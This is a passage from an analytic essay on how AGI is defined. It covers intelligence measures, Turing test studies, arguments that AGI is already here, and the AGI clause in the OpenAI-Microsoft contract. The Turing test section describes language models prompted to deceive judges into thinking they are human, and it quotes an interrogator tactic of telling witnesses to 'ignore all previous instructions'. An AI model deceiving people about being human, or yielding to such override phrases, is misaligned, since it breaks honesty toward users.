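We can define intelligence as chess by setting the weight of chess to 1 and every other weight to 0. The sum then reduces to the agent's chess score, and Deep Blue counts as one of the most intelligent things in the world. The persuasion definition puts all the weight on persuasion. Suppose a system scores 0.95 at persuasion and 0.05 on each of nine other tasks. The same system totals 0.14 with equal weights and 0.95 under the persuasion definition.

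The formula isn't a practical alternative, however. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that computers can only approach its value in the limit, so it's hard to build a real test from it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The formula gives chess too little weight for Deep Blue to score well, and it therefore gives running a hospital even less. As a result, it gives almost no credit for the abilities most people care about when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

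### Choosing the reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language and on which techniques have short names. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines were simple.

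Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction, for any agent whose behaviour a program can compute, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores as close as you like to the highest score available on that machine. This holds even for an agent that does nothing.

A measure of intelligence can favor a chosen agent by giving a great deal of weight to an environment that punishes any departure from that agent's behavior. As long as an agent acts exactly as the chosen agent would, it receives rewards as usual. If it ever does anything else, its reward is zero from then on. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, no other agent can do noticeably better than the chosen one.

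Leike and Hutter state the result about low scores only for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a different reference machine, AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. To prove this, they put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. The proof uses no fact about AIXI except its first action, so the same construction should work against any agent whose first action is predictable, although they don't say so.

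Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and they don't claim that two ordinary machines would give such different results. But they had no accepted way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones, and the attempt they discuss had failed. The claim that their do-nothing agent is among the most intelligent agents possible is trivially true, because the measure was built to reward doing nothing.

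### Is every AGI claim relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar tries to turn this kind of dependence into a general theory. He defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, the ability to adapt, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, the probability assigned to each task, the performance measure and the resource budget. According to his central theorem, the same system can be AGI for one choice of probabilities and not for another.

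He proves it by picking one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then giving each in turn a probability of 100%. This produces two narrow definitions, which unsurprisingly give different results. Nobody who wants AGI to mean broad ability would accept a set of probabilities that covers only one task, so the proof doesn't show that two reasonable choices of probabilities would give different results.

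Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. This doesn't follow from his theorem, which requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks and the system fails 1%, the mix would have to shift by about 4 percentage points towards tasks it fails before it stopped being AGI. A tiny shift would be enough if the system already failed 4.9%, but the same is true of any test with a pass mark.

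According to another theorem, a system isn't robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes it do substantially worse on any share of them, however small. The proof relies on the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. This holds only when δ is zero, so the proof doesn't work if the definition tolerates any failures.

Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem probably doesn't apply to his systems, because they work within fixed limits on time and computing power, while the theorem is about programs that may run forever. Even if it does apply, it rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, no method can determine for every program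 whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers can still test a particular sorting program and even prove it correct.

He is right that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and conditions, and this more modest point doesn't need the theorems. He also calls predictions of AGI's arrival category errors, but that is true only of predictions that don't specify the tasks and conditions. Even then, a claim can be safe to make, just as we can safely call an elephant heavy although "heavy" has no definite meaning without a comparison.

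### Would unlimited persuasion need general intelligence?

A defender of the persuasion definition could reply that the experiments tested a very limited kind of persuasion. Persuading anyone of anything would include convincing a mathematician that a proof works, a surgeon that she should change her technique and an engineer that a bridge is safe. They would all ask questions that only someone who knew the subject could answer. Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if they think solving it would take general intelligence, and unlimited persuasion seems a good candidate.

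This is partly right. Suppose that only 1% of systems without broad ability could pass a test of unlimited persuasion, and the other invented numbers stay the same. A pass would then raise the probability of broad ability from 10% to about 91%. But a definition that requires persuading "anyone" of "anything" includes the breadth that the narrow definition left out. The claim that AGI exists is then no longer trivially true, and nobody has shown that it is true, since the experiments covered short chats about British policies and small donations.

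It's also unclear whether even unlimited persuasion would require broad ability. A persuader only needs the listener to believe something, and quack doctors manage that without knowing any medicine. In the experiments, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. A mathematician who may be hard to fool with a bad proof might still believe a forged letter from a colleague she trusts. People have been wrong before about which problems need general intelligence. Machine translation was once considered AI-complete, but language models learned to do it while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere.

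### Moving the goalposts

Another reply is that critics never accept that a machine is intelligent, and that when a machine passes a test they named, they say the test never mattered. This habit is known as the "AI effect", which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up by saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, Altman complains that many people would have accepted systems like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier, but now treat them as nice little chatbots. He adds that he is glad people keep raising the standard, because it makes researchers work harder.

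Critics do sometimes behave like this, which is unfair. But it can also be reasonable to change your mind about a test. Before Deep Blue, every chess champion was a person with all the other human abilities, so it was sensible to guess that very few systems without broad ability could play at that level. Deep Blue showed that this guess was wrong. In the invented example's terms, the share of systems without broad ability that could pass was much higher than people had thought, so a pass became weaker evidence for every later machine too.

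We can usually tell the difference by asking whether the critic has a reason to trust the test less beyond the fact that a machine passed it. The machine's use of brute-force search is one such reason.

Altman is probably right about how people would have reacted ten years earlier. If they had seen a program discuss law and write poems, they would have assumed, from their experience of people, that it could also do everything else an educated adult does at a computer. They would have been wrong about the program, but those other abilities were part of what they meant by AGI. People who decline to call such a program AGI today have therefore not necessarily changed the word's meaning.

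Even if a critic is inconsistent, the machine may still lack broad ability. Those who claim success can also change the standard by lowering it, which is the change Ng warned about. Doing so after a disappointing result is as wrong as raising the standard after a good one.

### Definitions that nobody could meet

A definition can also be so demanding that the claim "AGI hasn't arrived" becomes trivially true. No human meets Ng's definition, any intellectual task that a human can carry out, though it sounds like ordinary human ability. Nobody can write symphonies, prove new theorems in geometry, diagnose rare diseases and translate between Finnish and Tamil, and most of us can't do any of these. If AGI has to match the best person at everything, a single failure shows that it hasn't arrived, and critics will be able to find one for a very long time.

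Under the broadest definition, AGI would have to solve every problem. Majumdar points out that this is impossible, because mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If we count only the problems that a machine could solve, then that restriction, rather than the word "every", determines what "AGI" means.

The harm again comes from the conclusions people draw. "AGI is nowhere near, so my job is safe" equivocates in the same way as the persuasion argument. If AGI means a system that can do everything any human can do, the speaker is claiming that a job is safe until such a system exists. But a system could replace an accountant without being able to write symphonies.

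A definition can still reasonably require more than ordinary human ability. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, each working in a different field, so it may be fairer to compare the model with a whole workforce than with one person. Much of what people hope for or fear from AGI, such as new physics or new weapons, is also beyond most people. Somebody who wants to know when AI could do science without human help should set a high standard. But if no system meets that standard, we have learned only that AI can't yet do science on its own. A much weaker system could still take a call-centre worker's job.

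## The Turing test and the claim that general intelligence is already here

Many people long treated passing the Turing test as the threshold for machine intelligence. Language models can now convince a judge in a short typed conversation that they are human, so anyone who defines AGI as passing the test must conclude that AGI already exists. Others make the same claim on much broader grounds, and their arguments are harder to answer.

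### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game. He rejected defining "think" by its ordinary use because an opinion poll could then answer the question, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers use now, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine, and both claim to be human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the human.

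Turing didn't set a pass mark for his test, although people often attach one to it. He predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that these figures are part of his forecast, not the test's criterion.

Turing expected typed conversation to demand many abilities, even though it looks like a narrow skill, because the interrogator can raise any subject. He wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor", and his own sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Unlike a fixed exam, the test lets an interrogator who suspects that the machine has memorised some poetry ask why one word is better than another, and then switch to cooking.

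To pass the Turing test, a machine has to be able to talk about anything and also deceive the interrogator into believing that it is the human. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong. A machine that added instantly and perfectly would reveal itself. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some critics think this makes the test too hard, because the human only has to be honest, while a brilliant machine that refused to lie would fail. Others think the test is too easy, because people are poor judges.

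### Two programs that fooled people

Critics who distrust the Turing test's judges usually cite ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone types that they are unhappy, the program can ask why they are unhappy, though it has no information about what unhappiness is. Some users nevertheless attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect.

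In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced about a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, treating Turing's forecast as the pass mark. A boy writing in a foreign language can misunderstand a question or know nothing about a subject without arousing suspicion, so the program could avoid much of what free conversation was supposed to test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Goostman as a program that exploited superficial cues and gullible judges.

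### Human and machine side by side

The first tests of modern language models used a simpler design, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best-performing prompt, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5. Interrogators correctly identified humans only 66% of the time. In this design, an interrogator who judges every partner to be human raises every system's score. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains that including ELIZA helps because, if interrogators can spot ELIZA but not GPT-4, gullibility can't be the whole reason for GPT-4's success.

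Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, which they released in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human on one side of a split screen and an AI on the other, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time.

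The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with ELIZA and the older GPT-4o as baselines. The minimal instructions told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona instructions also told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

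| System and instructions | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The interrogators identified ELIZA's human opponent about three times in four, so they weren't guessing. But they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times in four. Strictly speaking, the model was still distinguishable from a human, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some humans also seem more human than others, and that the interrogators were comparing each witness with their own idea of a person. They suggest that the human witnesses might have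 done as well with the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass, since every program needs instructions and a person also wrote ELIZA's rules. That seems right if the question is whether the model can imitate a human, but it is less convincing as a point about general intelligence, because the model had already been told it was in a Turing test and couldn't work out how to pass without the persona. Bergen concedes roughly this when he says the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

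The result also depends on who the judges are. With online workers, GPT-4.5 and Llama did not score significantly below 50% even with minimal instructions, so they would pass under a rule that fails a machine only when interrogators do significantly better than chance. They clearly failed with students, who may have had an advantage because they could ask about campus life. This kind of rule is also easier to satisfy in a small study, where even a fairly large difference may not be statistically significant.

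### More time, another language, and speech

Because five minutes is short and the typical game contained only eight messages, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and a fixed 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Tripling the time made ELIZA a little easier to identify as a machine but didn't help people identify the language models.

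Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment that human participants received and told it to write its own persona instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

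The judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3 games. The most misleading clue was colloquial language, which judges took as a sign of a human. This result is relevant to Bergen's remark because a newer model did seem human, apart from the length of its answers. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who choose correctly about two-thirds of the time. Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, the typical judge asked only five questions.

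In other tests, judges usually told humans and machines apart. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten experiments in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-4 nine times, though ten games with an older model are weak evidence. The paper calls for longer conversations that include voice and video. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were correct about 73% of the time. Humans and machines also still differ in text, even if people miss the differences. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues, one with a human witness and one with an AI, and the best model picked out the human one 78% of the time.

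An hour with a motivated expert would be a much harder test. Jones and Bergen used lay interrogators and didn't pay them extra for being right. They suggest recruiting experts, offering incentives and letting people practise. We don't know whether a persona that passes as human in 15 minutes of small talk would also pass in an hour with a motivated expert.

### What the interrogators asked about

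Turing expected the test to demand broad ability because the interrogator could ask about anything. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk 61% of the time and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences 50% of the time. They tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games. Interrogators most often based their verdicts on the witness's writing style. A gap in the witness's knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though it's unclear whether these tactics work or whether skilled people happened to use them.

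A free conversation allows a broad examination, but the judges seldom conducted one. They may have had good reason, since skill at arithmetic is no longer evidence that one is talking to a person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine must seem more human than about half of the people it competes against.

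The lowest scores in the table support their conclusion. With minimal instructions, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can translate, write programs and explain contracts, none of which ELIZA can do. The test therefore doesn't measure breadth of ability. If AGI meant passing it, whether a model counted as an AGI could depend on whether it had been told to use slang.

### The argument from generality

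A better argument for AGI starts from everything else that language models can do. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Earlier programs did one job each. A Stanford program from the 1970s diagnosed bacterial infections, for example, and could do nothing else. The new models were general in five ways:

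- They could discuss any topic that people had written about online.
- They could do many tasks, such as summarising, translating and answering customers.
- Some worked with images, sound and robots as well as text.
- They could converse in dozens of languages.
- They could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize the last of these because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of. They say general intelligence should be scored on many dimensions instead of judged yes or no, but they still see a real break between systems that do a predetermined set of tasks and systems that can take on new ones.

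"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compares the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. The comparison is probably too generous to the models. ENIAC's successors mostly do the same kinds of calculation faster and with more memory, but a 2023 model that couldn't carry out a month-long project wouldn't have managed it with more time.

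Their claim is also narrower than their title. They say the models were competent at almost any information task people can do, provided someone can put it into words and measure the performance. This leaves out a good deal of work, such as deciding which of two employees to promote. Like Mitchell, they accept that passing a law exam doesn't make a model a qualified lawyer.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that many people refuse to acknowledge AGI because of attachment to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special or worry about jobs, among other reasons. Some critics say that a system must handle symbols in a particular way, or be conscious, to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that no theory of consciousness would change how well a system performs a task. They say that if systems pass a test without deserving to, we should improve the test rather than add a rule about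 how to build the system. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed their essay in a long line of premature claims. He noted that Marvin Minsky apparently once thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision.

### The comment in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim that general intelligence is already here, with much stronger models as evidence. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments). They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

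*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy site Daily Nous' summary of the comment, reports that Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. They argue that we can still recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at sums. Chen and colleagues ask critics to apply the same standard to machines as to people. We judge whether people understand something by what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They argue that current models have gone beyond the Turing test to performance comparable with human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

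They also answer a series of objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too, and often state them confidently |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could still be intelligent |
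| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio |
| Models have no picture of the physical world | They only need to predict what would happen if things were different |

The answers about bodies and goals seem right for intelligence. But Daniel Story points out in the comments at Daily Nous that the definition covers almost everything humans can do, so an alien without motor control might be intelligent and still lack *general* intelligence in this sense. Will Conner makes a similar point about goals. If general intelligence includes setting new goals when circumstances change, an oracle lacks it, and Chen and colleagues don't show that including this ability is wrong. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that carries expectations about jobs and danger.

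The chess answer works only for somebody who cares about the finished skill. Two masters may play equally well, but if the rules changed, the one who learned in a year would probably adapt sooner. Another commenter notes that an expert can usually say which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are harder to predict. The answer about false memories doesn't address this difference.

### Does it matter how the machine does it?

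Several replies object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the classic counterexample at Daily Nous. A gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but the intelligence would belong to whoever wrote the table.

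No real system works like this, since the table wouldn't fit in the visible universe. Maudlin says that its size is irrelevant to a conceptual point, and he is right that the example refutes any *definition* of intelligence as giving good replies. The objection matters less if AGI means a system that can do people's work, because such a table, if it existed and anyone could consult it, would put as many people out of work as a machine that really thought.

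Maudlin has another argument that applies to real systems. We can tell at a glance that fruit in a shop grew on a tree. But if we knew that skilled forgers had been filling shops with imitations, we ought to look harder, and that wouldn't be prejudice. Similarly, it's reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. This is the strongest reply to the demand for equal standards, since we don't know which abilities go together in a machine. But the remedy is to give the machine a wider range of tests, which it might pass.

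Vannacci (2026) sets a stricter test in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show that the mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. No machine could meet this condition, because every machine has some mechanism that accounts for its behaviour. The brain presumably has one too, and people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained it.

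Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also replied in *Nature*, offer more concrete evidence. In one study, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models answered confidently even when the researchers had marked the evidence as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar outputs can come from different processes. But misplaced confidence is itself behaviour, so a better test can detect the difference. The finding therefore counts against judging by a few outputs more than against judging by behaviour in general.

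They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term. AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, they say, and some people have since redefined it as high benchmark scores or economic usefulness. But Gubrud's 1997 paper already described AGI by the jobs it could take over. Their criticism of benchmarks doesn't depend on this history. They say that models that do well on a test can become unreliable when the problem changes only modestly, and researchers can check this.

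### Ordinary tasks

Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from early 2026, argues from particular failures. He accepts that the models were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks of several hours. But he lists things at which, in his view, they were worse than almost all humans:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom;
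- finding their way around by sight, whether on a simple website or with a drone;
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, for example while running a vending machine;
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how sure they are of a statement;
- playing Pokémon as well as a child.

Making a sandwich would be another item if physical tasks counted. Todd adds that the models were weaker than human experts at original research and running a company.

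The list describes the models of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and parts of it may have aged quickly. Games are the clearest case, because GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 make it risky to cite them as something AI can't do, although a long Pokémon campaign is a different test. Success at persuasion doesn't refute the item about cheats, because persuading people is different from noticing when someone is persuading you. To update the items about the bathroom, the drone and the vending machine, someone has to try a newer system on those jobs, because a high score on another test isn't enough.

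Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and the models only need better software around them. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves. Even if they aren't, he says, building that software is a large part of the problem, and we don't have AGI until somebody has built it. This is fair if AGI means a working system. A forecaster would still want to know which explanation is right, since missing software could arrive much sooner than a missing ability.

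Todd also worries about announcing AGI too early. If people are told that AGI has arrived and their lives stay much the same, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and stop listening to warnings about systems that could run companies or do research on their own. This is the equivocation of the persuasion argument in reverse, because people would be treating the lack of disruption from a weaker system as evidence about a stronger one.

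### How much of this is about facts

The two sides agree on more facts than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes. Todd accepts that AI beats most people at a great many things. The remaining factual questions are fairly specific. For example, experiments can show whether a trained interrogator could tell a model from a person in an hour, whether a model can still solve a problem after a small change to it, and whether the latest systems still fail at the tasks on Todd's list.

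No experiment can settle which people a model should be compared with. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual human, whom we call generally intelligent despite many gaps in ability. Todd prefers skilled workers, because employers don't hire people at random. The choice matters for research or running a company, which most of us would do badly, but much less for having a bathroom decorated, since almost any adult could find a decorator and check on the work.

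Most of the remaining disagreement is about breadth. Chen and colleagues require "almost all" cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether managing a project for a month or learning a job over a year is among the few exceptions. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits deprive a person of general intelligence, and most people would probably agree. But they would also hesitate to put a patient who couldn't remember last week's meeting in charge of a month-long project. Chen and colleagues are asking whether a system has the kind of mind we credit to the patient, while Todd is asking whether it could do that kind of work.

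## Economic definitions and the OpenAI-Microsoft contract

Economic definitions of AGI are based on what work a machine can do rather than what kind of mind it has, which suits anyone who mainly wants to know how AI will affect jobs. OpenAI's Charter, its April 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of this definition has more than one reading, though it looks more exact than "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" because economists measure work. The ambiguity mattered because, for years, a great deal of money in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived.

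### The words of the Charter

The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes tools such as a combine harvester, which outperforms people at harvesting wheat but needs a driver. The phrase sets no threshold for autonomy, so it is unclear, for example, whether an AI qualifies if it works alone for a day and then needs a person to check the result.

"Systems" is plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each built for one job, could arguably meet the definition together without any of them being general. OpenAI's later wording, "a highly autonomous system", which VentureBeat quoted in 2023, rules this out. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention economics.

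In OpenAI's Charter, "humans" presumably means people who do the work for a living, since a bank would hire a trained auditor rather than a random adult. "Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so cooking, nursing and bricklaying count on a literal reading, though how much they count depends on how "most" is interpreted.

### An invented economy

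Suppose a country has 100 workers in five occupations. Everyone works 40 hours a week, and each occupation consists of ten tasks. An AI system outperforms the workers at some of these tasks:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks at which the AI is better | Weekly hours each worker spends on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | £80 | 8 | 30 |
| Programmers | 10 | £60 | 9 | 32 |
| Clerks | 20 | £20 | 10 | 40 |
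| Carers | 35 | £15 | 2 | 4 |
| Builders | 25 | £20 | 2 | 4 |

Whether this system outperforms humans at "most" of the work depends on the count:

| What "most" counts | The AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 31 of 50 (62%) | Yes |
| Wages | £63,300 of £113,000 (56%) | Yes |
| Hours | 1,660 of 4,000 (42%) | No |
| Whole jobs | 20 of 100 (20%) | No |

The AI passes when we count wages because lawyers and programmers earn so much, and it fails when we count hours because most people in this country are carers or builders. Only the clerks' jobs consist entirely of tasks the AI does better than people. If we leave out carers and builders because their work is mainly physical, the AI's share of hours rises from 42% to 89%, but its share of whole jobs rises only to 50%, which isn't more than half.

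A finance ministry worried about income tax might sensibly count wages, and a trade union might count whole jobs. Counting tasks is the weakest choice, because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the work. If we split the clerks' filing into five smaller tasks, the AI's share of tasks rises even though the AI hasn't changed.

The definition also needs a date, because the work people do changes. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of people who once did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators took over their job, but the workers could retrain for tasks that calculators couldn't do. A collection of narrow programs might outperform people at most of this year's work, then fall behind once people had moved to other jobs. A system with broad ability could learn the new jobs too.

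### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In July 2019, OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI planned to fund its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. By 2023, OpenAI was stating publicly that its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI.

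The clause fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which would be hard if one investor held the rights to it. But it also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ran out. This gave OpenAI's board a financial reason to define AGI loosely, and gave Microsoft a reason to insist on a definition that nobody could meet. Ticong (2025) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that Microsoft could have kept using existing models after a declaration of AGI, but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

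The two companies later agreed on a more concrete definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Time adds that declaring "sufficient AGI" remained at the board's "reasonable discretion".

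### Profit as a threshold

A profit threshold is useful in a contract because accountants can audit profits, and lawyers on both sides can use the same figure without first agreeing on what intelligence is. It also made commercial sense for the early investors' special rights to end once they had received everything OpenAI had promised them, although it was odd to call that point AGI.

A profit-based definition is harder to check than it looks, because the contract's reported wording refers to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits. Auditors can confirm profits that a company has already made, but judging that ability requires a forecast about customers, prices and rivals, which may be why OpenAI's board kept some discretion.

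The larger problem is that profit measures how well a company is doing rather than what its systems can do. Firms have made more than $100 billion from oil, phones and advertising without anything resembling general intelligence. A system that could do any job might make no profit if its owner gave it away, if a competitor sold an equally good one at cost, or if it was expensive to run. Time reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and losing money even on its $200-a-month subscription. The company didn't expect a profit until 2029. If the threshold meant profits already earned, nothing OpenAI built before then could count as AGI, however capable it was.

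The $100 billion threshold came from the returns OpenAI had promised its early investors, not from any measure of AI capability. If those investors had negotiated half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on such a declaration, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and could pursue AGI by itself or with others. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at roughly 20% of revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire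 in 2030.

The panel kept one side from judging its own case, but according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies didn't say who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Without a criterion, each expert would use their own definition, and whoever chose the experts could largely determine the answer.

On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the $100 billion figure applied. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" the previous August, when large payments depended on it.

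Two months after the joint statement, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is an inference, because the full contract isn't public, but AGI has no apparent role in the terms OpenAI has described. By the time Brockman said in September 2026 that for him "we're there", such a claim no longer put Microsoft's rights at risk.

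OpenAI kept AGI in its mission, but according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), its new principles give AGI less emphasis than the Charter did. OpenAI and Microsoft had every reason to get the wording of their contract right. They tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel, then settled on dates and a cap. They evidently found it easier to do without a definition of AGI, though that doesn't prove that nobody can write one good enough for a contract.

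### Two tests of paid work

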